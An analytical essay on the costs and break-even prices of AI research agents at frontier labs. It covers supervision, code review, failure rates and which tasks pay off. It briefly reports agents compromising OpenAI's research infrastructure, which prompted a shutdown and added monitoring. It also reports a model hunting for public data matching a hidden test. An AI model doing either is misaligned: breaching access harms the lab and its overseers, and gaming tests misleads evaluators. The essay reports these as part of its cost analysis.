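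Suppose a researcher spends 10 minutes giving instructions for a six-hour task and 20 minutes checking the result. Half of the tasks also need a 30-minute intervention, which adds 15 minutes on average. The total is 45 minutes. At $850 an hour, that costs $638 per task, or $106 per human-equivalent hour. If one task in four fails and takes just as much attention, the cost rises to $142. Either way, an agent that costs $20 to run costs several times as much to supervise. (If a $150-an-hour engineer can do the supervising, the $106 falls to $19, so it matters a lot whose time the agent takes.)

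If supervising a six-hour task takes 45 minutes, one person can supervise the work of eight people. The ten instances that do the work of 168 people would then need 21 full-time supervisors. That would be a problem for a lab that bought the agents because it couldn't hire enough researchers.

Agents also save staff some time. OpenAI says that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several teams held to help researchers with failing experiments, because agents took over the troubleshooting. One team stopped holding the sessions and now works on other improvements. A full account would subtract the value of the hours saved from the cost of supervision.

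A human-level system should need no more direction than a colleague does. But a lab won't know at first that it has such a system, and will have to check the system's work to find out.

Anthropic warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic now also has Claude review proposed changes. In a retrospective test, these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so someone else would still have had to find the rest.

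An ordinary software company has already run into this bottleneck. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a firm whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that colleagues normally review before merging. The firm put no limit on spending for AI tools, and these were the results by April 2026:

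| Measure | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The firm's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled. After adjusting for size, pull requests labelled as AI-authored also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month.

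Spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The cost per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19. Twenty minutes of human review at $150 an hour costs $50, so careful review could still cost more than the tokens.

The firm mostly coped by reviewing less. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes afterward, and follow-up fixes didn't increase noticeably. This is decent evidence that a company can cut back on human review of ordinary code without a sudden drop in quality, at least for a while. But He and colleagues couldn't observe outages or slow damage to the code. They also caution that developers chose when to adopt AI, so the exact size of its effect on output is uncertain.

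Research code is riskier to leave unread than product code, because customers often complain about a bug in a product, while a bug in an experiment can produce a good-looking result that misdirects the lab's next training run. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers report that the volume, size and poor quality of AI-assisted changes can tire reviewers and lead to shallow or skipped reviews. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review the code. A frontier lab could save a lot of money by doing the same, but it would need some other reason to trust its results.

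### Security and downtime

On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are isolated environments where a model can run code. The company soon restored the service with significant new restrictions, and the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the restrictions. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

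Some training of Astra continued between July 20 and August 6, but most of the compute went to testing safety and security improvements. On August 7, early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to further restrictions. Astra lost chips as a result, but other models used about 85 percent of them.

A lab therefore loses less than the full price of the displaced chips, but it still loses some value on those it reassigns. Suppose restrictions displace work worth $100 million. The lab finds other uses for 85 percent of the chips, which then produce 80 percent as much value as before. It loses $15 million on the idle chips and $17 million on the reassigned ones, for a total of $32 million. Researchers' lost time and any harm to outsiders would add to that total.

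To include incidents in the hourly cost of an agent, a lab can treat them like an insurance premium:

expected loss per human-equivalent hour = (yearly chance of an incident × cost of the incident) / human-equivalent hours per year

Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or $137 million a day. An incident that wastes 5 percent of that compute for two weeks would cost about $96 million. Ten instances that run all year, each doing four hours of human work per hour, produce about 350,000 human-equivalent hours. If they have a 10 percent chance of causing such an incident during the year, the expected loss is about $27 per human-equivalent hour, and if the chance is 1 percent, it is under $3.

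The chance is invented, and nobody has enough experience with human-level agents to estimate it well. The estimate should include only the risk that the research agents add. A lab that trains models to sell would face some of these incidents anyway, so it would be wrong to attribute all of OpenAI's lost time in July and August to its automated researchers. But a research agent may need access to valuable code and large clusters, and a more capable one could do more damage with them.

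Safeguards cost money even in a year without incidents. OpenAI hardened its research environments, tested them against attacks, and extended its monitoring. Some of these costs grow with use. If a second model reads everything an agent does and costs a tenth as much to run, it adds 10% to the inference bill. Other costs are mostly fixed, so the cost per instance is higher when there are fewer instances. A secure environment that costs $10 million a year adds about $29 per human-equivalent hour if ten instances use it, and 29 cents if a thousand do.

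## At what price would a handful of instances pay off?

A more expensive model raises only one of the four costs of an agent's work, the inference. A lab that knows roughly what it will spend on experiments and supervision can therefore work backwards to the break-even price, the most it could pay for inference without losing money. (The calculations below leave out losses from incidents, which came to $27 or less per human-equivalent hour in the earlier example.)

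### Replacing an hour of a researcher's work

Suppose a task takes a researcher one hour. The researcher's loaded hourly cost is W and the experiments cost E, so the finished task costs W + E. An agent that attempts the same task runs the same experiments, uses p dollars of inference, and takes up V dollars of somebody's time for instructions and checking. It succeeds with probability s. If it fails, the lab throws the result away and tries again, so a success takes 1/s attempts on average and costs

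(p + E + V) / s

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, use a simpler version of this ratio, with only the model's own cost on top, and compare it with the cost of hiring a human expert. Here the human alternative costs W + E. The agent costs the same when p equals

p* = s(W + E) − E − V

Take an agent that succeeds half the time, with $100 of experiments per attempt and ten minutes of supervision at the researcher's own rate. If the researcher costs $750 an hour, which is OpenAI's average stock grant without salary, the supervision costs $125 and

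p* = 0.5 × $850 − $100 − $125 = $200

If the researcher costs METR's $150 an hour, the supervision costs $25 and

p* = 0.5 × $250 − $100 − $25 = $0

The same agent is worth up to $200 an hour in place of the first researcher, but isn't worth using in place of the second even if inference is free.

p is the price of one attempt at an hour's work. Because s already accounts for failures, a lab that uses the price per finished hour for p counts them twice. If a system makes hundreds of tries and picks the best, as it might at the $2,000 reference price, the whole batch is one attempt.

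When the supervisor costs as much as the researcher and spends a share v of an hour on each attempt, the formula becomes

p* = (s − v)W − (1 − s)E

An agent that takes ten minutes of a researcher's time per attempt has to succeed more than one time in six to save the researcher time overall. It also has to save enough to pay for the experiments its failures waste.

*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks from across the economy, provides real numbers for the same calculation. On 220 of its tasks, a professional's work cost $361 on average and checking a model's version cost $86. Experts preferred GPT-5's version 39 percent of the time. With no experiments to pay for, GPT-5's break-even price was about $55 per task, and it cost about 76 cents. They preferred GPT-4o's version only 12.5 percent of the time, so its break-even price was −$41. Trying GPT-5 once on every task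 and having a person redo the failures cut the total cost by only about 15 percent, because checking and redoing the work cost so much more than the model.

### How much each assumption matters

The formula holds if the lab notices every failure, a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, every attempt costs the same, and the researcher is certain to deliver usable work. If the researcher would do so only 80 percent of the time, the human alternative costs $850 / 0.8, and the break-even price rises from $200 to about $306.

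The break-even price p* is the same whether a lab retries the agent after a failure or gives the task to a person. Trying the agent once and giving any failure to a person costs p + E + V + (1 − s)(W + E), and setting this equal to W + E gives the same p* as before. *GDPval* calculates the cost of both policies. A lab can therefore use the formula to decide on a first attempt without knowing how retries would go.

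The next table starts from the $200 example and changes one input at a time. Its last column lists which of the three reference prices the agent could cover. These prices range from $20, for a system much like today's agents, to $2,000, for one that reaches human level by brute force.

| Change to the example | Break-even price | Reference prices covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $20, and $200 exactly |
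| Agent succeeds 25% of the time | −$13 | None |
| Agent succeeds 90% of the time | $540 | $20 and $200 |
| Researcher costs $150 an hour | $0 | None |
| Researcher costs $1,550 an hour | $467 | $20 and $200 |
| Researcher costs $15,000 an hour | $4,950 | All three |
| No experiments | $250 | $20 and $200 |
| Experiments cost $500 | $0 | None |
| Experiments cost $2,000 | −$750 | None |
| No supervision | $325 | $20 and $200 |
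| 30 minutes of supervision | −$50 | None |

(Supervision stays at ten minutes when the researcher's pay changes, so its cost changes too.)

Frontier labs spend roughly $2,000 per hour on experiments on average. At that rate, an agent that fails half the time is far too wasteful to replace anyone. It would need to succeed 78 percent of the time to be worth $20 an hour, and 85 percent of the time to be worth $200. Reliability matters much more for work with expensive experiments than for fixing code, where a failed attempt wastes little except tokens.

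A true human-level system would succeed as often as the researcher, so s would be 1. The cost of experiments then cancels out and p* is W − V, or $625 in the example. This is well above the $200 price but far below the $2,000 price. Only the star researcher's row reaches $2,000, and that row assumes that the agent can do a star's work and that a lab would gain as much from a second star as from the first, which is doubtful.

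### Mistakes that nobody catches

An unnoticed failure costs more than a failure the lab throws away, because people build on it. Let u be the chance that an attempt fails without anyone noticing, and D the damage from using the wrong result, including the cost of eventually redoing the work. The break-even price then falls by

u × (D − W − E)

If one attempt in twenty is an unnoticed failure, the $200 in the example drops to zero when D reaches $4,850. At $2,000 an hour for experiments, a wrong result could do that much damage by sending a researcher in the wrong direction for just two or three hours.

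More checking catches more mistakes but also costs more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a sensible person should check a draft. The model treats checking as a search, in which each further minute has the same chance of finding a defect that is still there. If a defect takes κ minutes to find on average and R minutes to repair, and costs c minutes later if nobody finds it, the best checking time for a draft with error rate q is

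κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R)

Checking isn't worth the time if the error rate is below a threshold, q†. In Lijo's example, a defect takes five minutes to find, ten to repair, and 600 to clean up if missed, so q† is about 0.85 percent. For an agent that fails half the time, the formula gives about 20 minutes of checking, twice as long as in the $200 example. At $750 an hour, the longer check lowers the break-even price to about $70.

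In this model, someone who believes the agent is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the missed defects are counted. Lijo tested the effect of such misplaced trust on an AI reviewer that checked drafts against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true figure, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of drafts, compared with none when given the true rate. The test used one AI model following explicit instructions about costs, so it is weak evidence about how researchers would behave, but it is quite relevant to a lab that plans to have one model check another.

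A lab can't assume that an agent has become good enough to leave unchecked, either. Lijo calculates that a lab would have to check 352 drafts in a row carefully and find no defects to be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent. The drafts also have to be of the same kind. That is feasible for routine code changes, but a lab with ten instances working on its hardest research problems may never see 352 similar tasks.

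### When nobody else would do the work

If the lab can't hire another researcher, the added-value test applies, and the value of the finished work, B, takes the place of W + E. An attempt has a chance s of producing that value and still costs p + E + V, so

p* = sB − E − V

In the earlier example, an hour on the efficiency project was worth $5,000, after allowing for the chance that the idea wouldn't work. If the agent succeeds half the time (s = 0.5), experiments cost $100 and supervision costs $125, the break-even price is $2,275. The variable s is the chance that the agent does the work as well as a skilled person would. It excludes the risk that the idea itself fails, because the $5,000 already accounts for that.

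This ceiling can be far above any wage because B depends on the lab's business rather than on the labour market that sets pay. If a lab's compute bill doubles, a 1 percent saving is worth twice as much, but a researcher's pay needn't double. B can also be low. When the idea had only a one in two hundred chance of working, B was $500 an hour, which gives a break-even price of $25. If B is $250 an hour, the break-even price is −$100.

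If the experiments cost $2,000 an hour instead of $100, the $2,275 ceiling falls to $375.

Supervision may also cost more than the supervisor's pay. A lab that can't hire enough researchers has to take the ten minutes from one it already employs, who could have spent them on work worth $5,000 an hour. Ten minutes are then worth $833, and the break-even price falls from $2,275 to $1,567. The shortage of researchers that makes the agent's work valuable also raises the cost of supervising it, so an agent that can work alone has a much higher break-even price at such a lab.

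### Ten instances against a thousand

Ten instances at $2,000 per agent-hour cost

10 × 8,760 hours × $2,000 = $175 million a year

A lab with a $10 billion compute bill would recover this cost by cutting the bill by about 1.8 percent for a year. If rivals caught up after six months, the cut would have to be 3.5 percent. If the savings lasted the full year but the instances' discoveries affected only a fifth of the bill, they would have to cut that fifth by about 9 percent.

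These improvements are big, but not absurd for the equivalent of 168 extra researchers. At four human-equivalent hours per agent-hour, the lab pays $500 per human-equivalent hour. At the highest reference price, $2,000 per human-equivalent hour, an agent-hour would cost $8,000, and the ten instances would have to cut the bill by 7 percent to pay for themselves.

Experiments and supervision add to the cost of inference. The ten instances attempt about 350,000 hours of work a year. If each hour of that work needs $100 of experiments and $125 of supervision, the required cut rises from 1.8 to 2.5 percent. If it needs $2,000 of experiments instead, the required cut rises to 9.2 percent, and inference becomes a small part of the total cost.

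A thousand instances at $2,000 per agent-hour would cost $17.5 billion, which is more than the whole bill. No efficiency gain could cover that cost, since a lab can't save more than it spends. To pay for themselves, the instances would have to make better models that bring in more revenue.

Even a much smaller workforce runs into diminishing returns. In METR's apple-picking model, an agent's performance relative to a person's depends on how much work agents have already done on the problem, but not on how much people have done. METR likens starting from code that another agent has improved to starting partway along the agent's own curve. A lab that has already run cheap agents over its training code may therefore have used up many of the gains that would have paid for the first expensive ones, unless the expensive agents can find improvements that the cheap ones couldn't.

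Suppose the instances can find at most $1 billion a year of savings, and every ten find 30 percent of whatever remains. N instances then save $1 billion × (1 − 0.7^(N/10)):

| Instances | Yearly inference cost at $2,000 per agent-hour | Yearly savings | Gain or loss | Break-even price per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $175 million | $300 million | $125 million | $3,425 |
| 20 | $350 million | $510 million | $160 million | $2,911 |
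| 50 | $876 million | $832 million | −$44 million | $1,899 |
| 100 | $1.75 billion | $972 million | −$780 million | $1,109 |
| 1,000 | $17.5 billion | $1 billion | −$16.5 billion | $114 |

The lab does best with about 20 instances. The second ten cost $175 million and save another $210 million, but the next ten would save only another $147 million. Fifty instances would save far more than twenty, but they would cost more than they save.

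A lower price doesn't justify a proportionally larger workforce. At $80 per agent-hour (the $20 reference price times four hours of work per hour), a thousand instances would be profitable overall. But nearly all the savings would come from the first hundred or so, and the lab would profit most from running about 110. Cutting the price by a factor of 25 therefore makes it worth running only five or six times as many instances. This result depends heavily on the invented $1 billion ceiling, and a lab with many unrelated problems could make good use of more instances.

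### What else could the chips do?

The $175 million is a list price. At Anthropic's average ratio of revenue to serving cost, the ten instances would use only about $26 million of compute. A 0.26 percent cut in the bill would recover that amount. The lab needs the full 1.8 percent cut only if customers are waiting to use the chips.

The same correction reduces the compute cost of the thousand instances to about $2.6 billion. A lab with a $10 billion compute bill would have enough chips to run them, but they would take up about a quarter of those chips. At that scale, the lab would be turning away its best customers as well as its least profitable ones, so average revenue per dollar of compute is a poor guide to what it would lose.

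The chips used for experiments have other uses too. If the $100 of experiments in the first example displaces $700 of sales, the break-even price under the replacement formula falls from $200 to −$100. The researcher's experiments would also displace sales, but the agent needs twice as many experiments for each finished task.

The chips may be worth more to the lab's other research than to customers. In the table above, the first ten instances save $1.71 per dollar of inference. If the lab's human researchers have experiments waiting that would return $2 per dollar of chips, the lab should run those first, even though the instances are profitable. Nobody knows an experiment's return in advance, but the lab can at least ask the researchers who would give up chips what they expect to lose.

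### Speed, long hours and shared context

An instance that runs around the clock does more work per year, but this doesn't make each hour of its work more valuable. The extra value comes from getting results sooner.

A 500-hour project that finds a 1 percent saving on the $10 billion bill is worth $100 million a year until rivals publish the same idea. A researcher needs three months to finish it, while an agent that does four hours of a researcher's work per hour and runs continuously needs just over five days. If rivals publish a year after the start, the researcher's version is worth $75 million and the agent's $99 million. If they publish after four months, the researcher's version is worth about $8 million and the agent's about $32 million. Speed therefore raises the ceiling by a larger proportion when a lab's lead is short.

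Five days is optimistic, because experiments still take time to run and people have to keep up with the work. Lijo points out that time spent instructing, waiting and checking limits the speed-up, however good the model is. On *GDPval*, where an expert needed 109 minutes to review work that took 404 minutes to do, he calculates that GPT-5 could speed up the work by at most 3.6 times. At ten minutes of supervision per hour of work, the 500-hour project needs 83 hours of supervision, or about two working weeks for one person.

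Instances can also share what they learn. One instance can spend a day reading a lab's code and old experiment logs, and the lab can then start nine others from its notes. Nine new hires would each have to do the reading themselves. Context like this affects performance. When the benchmark's developers cut its prompts to 42 percent of their usual length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring the missing details. If shared context raised the success rate in the first example from 50 to 70 percent, the break-even price would rise from $200 to $370. But if the first instance misunderstands the code, the other nine will start with the same misunderstanding.

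### Retries on hard tasks

When the same thing causes every failure, retries are much less useful. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time on half of a lab's tasks and 10 percent of the time on the other half. Its average is 50 percent, as in the first example, so the first attempt is still worth up to $200. After a failure, however, the task has a 90 percent chance of being a hard one, so the next attempt has only an 18 percent chance of success. Its break-even price is 0.18 × $850 − $225 = −$72. The lab should hand the task to a person after a single failure, even if inference is free.

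A lab that kept retrying would need an average of 5.6 attempts per task, not the two that the overall success rate suggests. Erol and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating the cost separately for each problem. If a model can never solve a problem, the cost is infinite, so they include a human expert as an alternative. They also found that majority voting, which asks a model the same question many times and takes the most common answer, rarely justified its cost. Their models date from 2024 and early 2025 and answered short questions, but the result is a reason to be cautious about paying $2,000 an hour for brute force.

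Retries aren't always this bad. A supervisor can explain what went wrong, which should improve the next attempt. *GDPval* notes that its calculation underrates models because it ignores this.

### Does the cost explode on long tasks?

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for METR's data: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success probability, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of 32-hour tasks and 6% of 64-hour tasks. Ord suggested that long tasks might be chains of smaller ones, where failing any one means failing the whole task.

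If that is right, every 16 hours added to a task doubles the average number of attempts needed for a success, so the cost of a success grows exponentially with the task's length. A month-long project of 160 hours takes 1,024 attempts on average, and at $20 per human-equivalent hour the inference alone costs about $3.3 million. A $750-an-hour researcher would finish the project for $136,000, including experiments. A cheaper model would barely help. In the replacement example, the longest task worth giving this agent is 29 hours at $20 an hour and 31 hours if inference is free.

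Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during the task:

s = 2^(−(t / T)^k)

Here t is the task's length and T is the 50% time horizon. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as Ord proposed. If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the agent gets further into the task. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. These results convinced Ord that his constant rate was probably wrong, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he puts k at about 0.6 for most agents.

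METR itself uses a third curve, which falls more slowly still on long tasks. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% time horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a curve with that shape gives roughly s = 1 / (1 + t/T). For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the three curves imply these numbers of attempts per success:

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate, k = 0.6 | METR's type of curve |
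|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 40 hours | 5.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 80 hours | 32 | 6.2 | 6 |
| 160 hours | 1,024 | 16 | 11 |

The evidence for exponential growth in the number of attempts is therefore poor, but the evidence against it isn't strong either. At k = 0.9, the upper end of Hamilton's range, the month-long project would still take about 250 attempts. Hamilton found that his formula fitted better for seven models and METR's curve for seven others, and there is little data on very long tasks. Longer tasks in the data are also generally harder, so it's difficult to tell whether length or difficulty causes the failures.

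For a lab, the choice of curve matters most on tasks a few times longer than the horizon. When an agent replaces the $750 researcher on a 40-hour task, the break-even price is −$75 with a constant failure rate, $31 with the declining rate and $18 with METR's type of curve. At 80 hours, it is below zero on all three. Agents can break even on much longer tasks when the work is worth $5,000 an hour. With the declining rate, even the month-long project has a break-even price of $92, although the agent succeeds only 6 percent of the time.

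Sixteen attempts may be too few. In his original paper, Ord warns that if some tasks are easier than others, a constant failure rate on each task can look like a declining rate when averaged across all of them. The 6 percent could then come from a few month-long projects that the agent usually completes and many that it almost never does. The first attempt would still have a 6 percent chance of success, but retrying the failures would almost never work, as with the hard tasks above.

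A declining failure rate also means that agents are less reliable on short tasks than a constant rate would suggest. With a 16-hour horizon, a constant rate implies 99 percent success on tasks of about 14 minutes, while a declining rate implies it only on tasks of under a minute. Ord considers these estimates deeply uncertain, but they give a lab no reason to stop checking short tasks.

If the lab stopped each attempt as soon as it failed, and the failure rate were constant, the month-long project would be about seven times cheaper. It would still need nearly 150 hours of attempts for each hour of finished work. Checking the work in pieces saves far more. If the lab can divide the project into ten 16-hour pieces and check each before starting the next, it repeats only the pieces that fail and needs about 320 hours of attempts in total. This works for research that someone can check along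 the way. But if the agent chose the wrong question in the first week, every piece might pass its check and the project would still be worthless.

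## Which research tasks gain most?

An agent that costs $200 per human-equivalent hour can be a bargain on one research task and a waste of money on another, even if it is equally good at both. Five properties of a task raise the price a lab can afford:

- The result is cheap to check. Researchers then spend less time on each attempt, and the lab is less likely to build on a mistake.
- The task needs little experiment compute per hour of thought. If an agent succeeds half the time and each attempt uses $2,000 of chips, every success costs an extra $2,000 in wasted experiments.
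- The result applies to a large compute bill, so that even a small percentage saving is worth a lot.
- The lab can split the task among parallel instances. It gets the result sooner, and the tenth copy keeps more of the first one's value.
- Delay is costly, because chips or people are waiting for the answer or a rival might find it first.

A task can have all five and still not justify an expensive system. If fixing a bug is worth $1,000 and a $20 agent can fix it, the lab has no reason to pay $200. The higher price is justified only for work that the cheaper agent would do worse, more slowly or not at all.

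The table applies the five properties to seven common tasks. The entries are judgements, and a particular project could easily be an exception.

| Task | Cheap to check? | Experiment compute | Compute bill affected | Easy to split? | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training or serving code | Yes: time it and compare outputs | Low | Large, sometimes every chip | Yes: one piece of code each | Savings lost every day |
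| Debugging a failing run | Usually: the run works again | Low | The stalled run | Partly: one suspected cause each | Very high while chips wait |
| Monitoring runs | Partly: false alarms show quickly, missed faults don't | Almost none | Every run in progress | Yes: one run each | High once something breaks |
| Tuning settings | Yes, but lucky results look real | High | Usually one training stage | Yes: one set of values each | Moderate |
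| Building evaluations | No: a bad test also produces scores | Low | Indirect: every decision that uses the scores | Yes: one subject each | High if a launch is waiting |
| Designing a new architecture | Only partly, without a large run | Very high | Most future training and serving | Ideas split well, the large run doesn't | High if rivals are close |
| Choosing a research direction | No: the answer may take months | Low to choose, very high to carry out | Potentially the whole research budget | Poorly | High if a whole team is waiting |

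### Speeding up code

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the training code for a small AI model as much as possible. The code must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

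The task suits an agent very well because each trial is short and a clock measures progress. A 52-fold speed-up is slightly less than three successive fourfold speed-ups (4 × 4 × 4 = 64). At a steady pace, a person would need about 12 to 24 hours to match it, and probably longer, since the easiest gains tend to come first.

But the 52-fold figure is a poor guide to what an agent could save on a lab's real training code. Anthropic itself warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and further improvements can quickly become harder to find. In the NanoGPT contest, METR estimates that a 1 percent speed-up cost about $200 of human labour during the first 18 or so records, which mostly borrowed known techniques, and about $2,500 after that. A frontier lab has presumably already made most of the cheap improvements to its training code.

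Google has found savings in code it already used heavily. Its agent AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write programs, scores them automatically, and builds on the best ones. According to Google DeepMind (2025), AlphaEvolve sped up one of Gemini's kernels, a small routine the chips run repeatedly, by 23 percent. That cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The work took days of automated experiments instead of the weeks experts would have needed.

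The gap between 23 percent and 1 percent comes from how little of the training time the kernel took up. If a routine takes up a share f of the total time and becomes k times as fast, the total falls by

f × (1 − 1/k)

Making the kernel 1.23 times as fast cut training time by 1 percent, which implies that the kernel took up about 5 percent of the training run. Even a kernel that took no time would therefore have saved only about 5 percent. A lab with a few expensive instances should assign them to the routines that use the most chip time, even if a routine that uses less has more obvious flaws.

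### Debugging and monitoring

Anthropic's best example of debugging began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude went through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time, and found that an obscure debugging flag was causing the crashes. It then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days.

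That speed can be worth far more than the labour it saves. Suppose a fault stalls 10,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, and a person would need 20 hours of work, spread over two and a half days, to fix it. If the agent fixes it in two hours, the lab avoids 58 hours of idle chips, worth $1.16 million, or $58,000 per human-equivalent hour. If the lab can put 85 percent of the chips to equally good use in the meantime, the figure falls to $8,700, which is still more than four times the $2,000 reference price.

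Few debugging jobs are that urgent. A lab can often undo a bad upgrade and get its chips working again long before anyone finds the faulty setting. Anthropic also chose this case as an illustration, so it was probably one of the better ones. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76 percent of the company's most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. That rate is high for work where a failed attempt wastes little compute, although an agent with access to a live cluster can also make an incident worse.

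Hours saved can also exaggerate the value of an agent's work. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of API errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic counts this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. If so, the company evidently didn't think the fixes were worth four years of an engineer's time, and four years of pay would overstate their value.

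Epoch AI lists monitoring as a separate part of research work from debugging, and most hours of it are uneventful. If a run costs $20,000 an hour and a fault would otherwise go unnoticed for three hours once every 100 hours, constant monitoring is worth up to $600 an hour.

A lab can collect most of that $600 without a human-level system. An agent that costs $20 an hour can watch the charts and call in a more expensive one when something looks wrong. The expensive system is worth its price in the few hours when the cause is hard to find, or when it spots a problem the cheaper one would miss.

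OpenAI has some evidence that agents already do a good deal of this work. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of its main internal channels for technical help, and as far as the company knows, they haven't moved to another channel staffed by people.

### Tuning settings and building evaluations

A lab probably has the least reason to buy an expensive agent for tuning. The work is easy to divide and score, but cheap agents already do much of it. When METR ran GPT-5.5 on the NanoGPT contest, the model produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly by changing a few settings. The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

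The TasteVal results are similar. Jaffe and Sherburn found that most submissions only tuned a known recipe among runs less than half as efficient with chips as the best expert, while most submissions among the more efficient runs combined several known techniques. This doesn't prove that tuning caused the poor results. Weaker models may tune because they have no better ideas, but a lab that pays for a stronger model presumably wants those better ideas.

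The value of an evaluation is harder to estimate. Suppose a lab uses one to choose between two training recipes, and the better recipe would save 2 percent of a $1 billion training budget, or $20 million. An evaluation that picks the better recipe 90 percent of the time is worth $6 million more than one that picks it 60 percent of the time. If building the better evaluation takes 200 human-equivalent hours, each hour is worth $30,000.

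The lab can't easily tell which evaluation it has paid for, because it would have to train with both recipes to find out. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on some tasks, the models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its tests often predicted the real scores poorly. A lab that didn't check carefully might have accepted either kind of test, since both produce a number.

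### A small saving everywhere or one big idea

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres. Google Cloud says the new rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. On a $10 billion compute bill, the same saving would be worth $70 million a year. That would pay for 35,000 human-equivalent hours even at $2,000 an hour, or more than 17 years of one researcher's work.

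The saving is small, but it applies to nearly everything the company runs. A lab can also test a scheduling rule on a few machines before using it on the rest. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the agent's algorithms are now in use across critical parts of Google's infrastructure, so at least some of its discoveries worked outside the test. Google doesn't give the cost of the searches or the number that failed. The cost probably wouldn't change the conclusion at this scale, but a high failure rate would make the next search less worthwhile.

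A new pretraining idea can be worth more than this, but testing it may cost far more. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) METR notes that a lab may not know how well a pretraining method works on a frontier model until it has spent millions of dollars on compute.

Suppose one idea in twenty works and saves 5 percent of a $2 billion training budget, or $100 million, and a large run to test it costs $10 million. Testing an idea then has an expected value of

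0.05 × $100 million − $10 million = −$5 million

The lab would lose money on such ideas even if an agent produced them for nothing.

A cheap preliminary test can make these ideas worth paying for. Suppose a small run costs $200,000, lets every good idea through, and stops nine out of ten bad ones. Only 14.5 percent of ideas then go on to the $10 million run, and the average idea is worth $3.35 million after paying for both runs. If each idea takes 500 human-equivalent hours of thought, the lab could pay up to $6,700 per hour. But if the small run stops only half of the bad ideas, the average idea again loses money, by $450,000, even if the thinking is free.

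How much a lab can afford to pay for an agent to do architecture work therefore depends at least as much on the lab's small-scale tests as on the agent. If a lab's small runs predict large ones well, it could have several expensive instances work on new architectures. A lab without good small-scale tests should probably have the instances build those first.

Original ideas also take more work to find. METR estimates that people in the NanoGPT contest spent roughly eight times as many hours per 1 percent of speed-up on changes they invented as on changes they copied. METR calls these estimates very speculative, and they leave out the work of inventing the copied techniques in the first place. Still, a lab that has already copied everything useful would have to put in the extra hours to find its next improvement.

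### Is research judgement worth the most?

Research judgement means deciding which problems to pursue, which results to trust and when to give up. There is a good case for spending the most on AI for this task, because a few hours of judgement can determine how other people spend thousands of hours. A group of 20 researchers costs $57,000 an hour, at $850 of pay and $2,000 of experiments per researcher-hour. If the group's work is worth what the lab pays for it, a system that costs $2,000 an hour and advises the group full time would cover its cost by making that work 3.5 percent more valuable.

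Good judgement also becomes relatively scarcer as other work gets cheaper. Anthropic says its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. Cheap agents can already speed up code and tune settings, so judgement may be one of the few areas where they couldn't compete with a much more capable system.

Jaffe and Sherburn also found a hint that paying for more thinking can improve a model's judgement. They did not let Opus 5.0 sit idle between experiments until it had generated at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model often began to write down numerical predictions and its reasons for abandoning an experiment early. It used chips 1.38 times as efficiently as the normal version, and its total cost was 53 percent higher.

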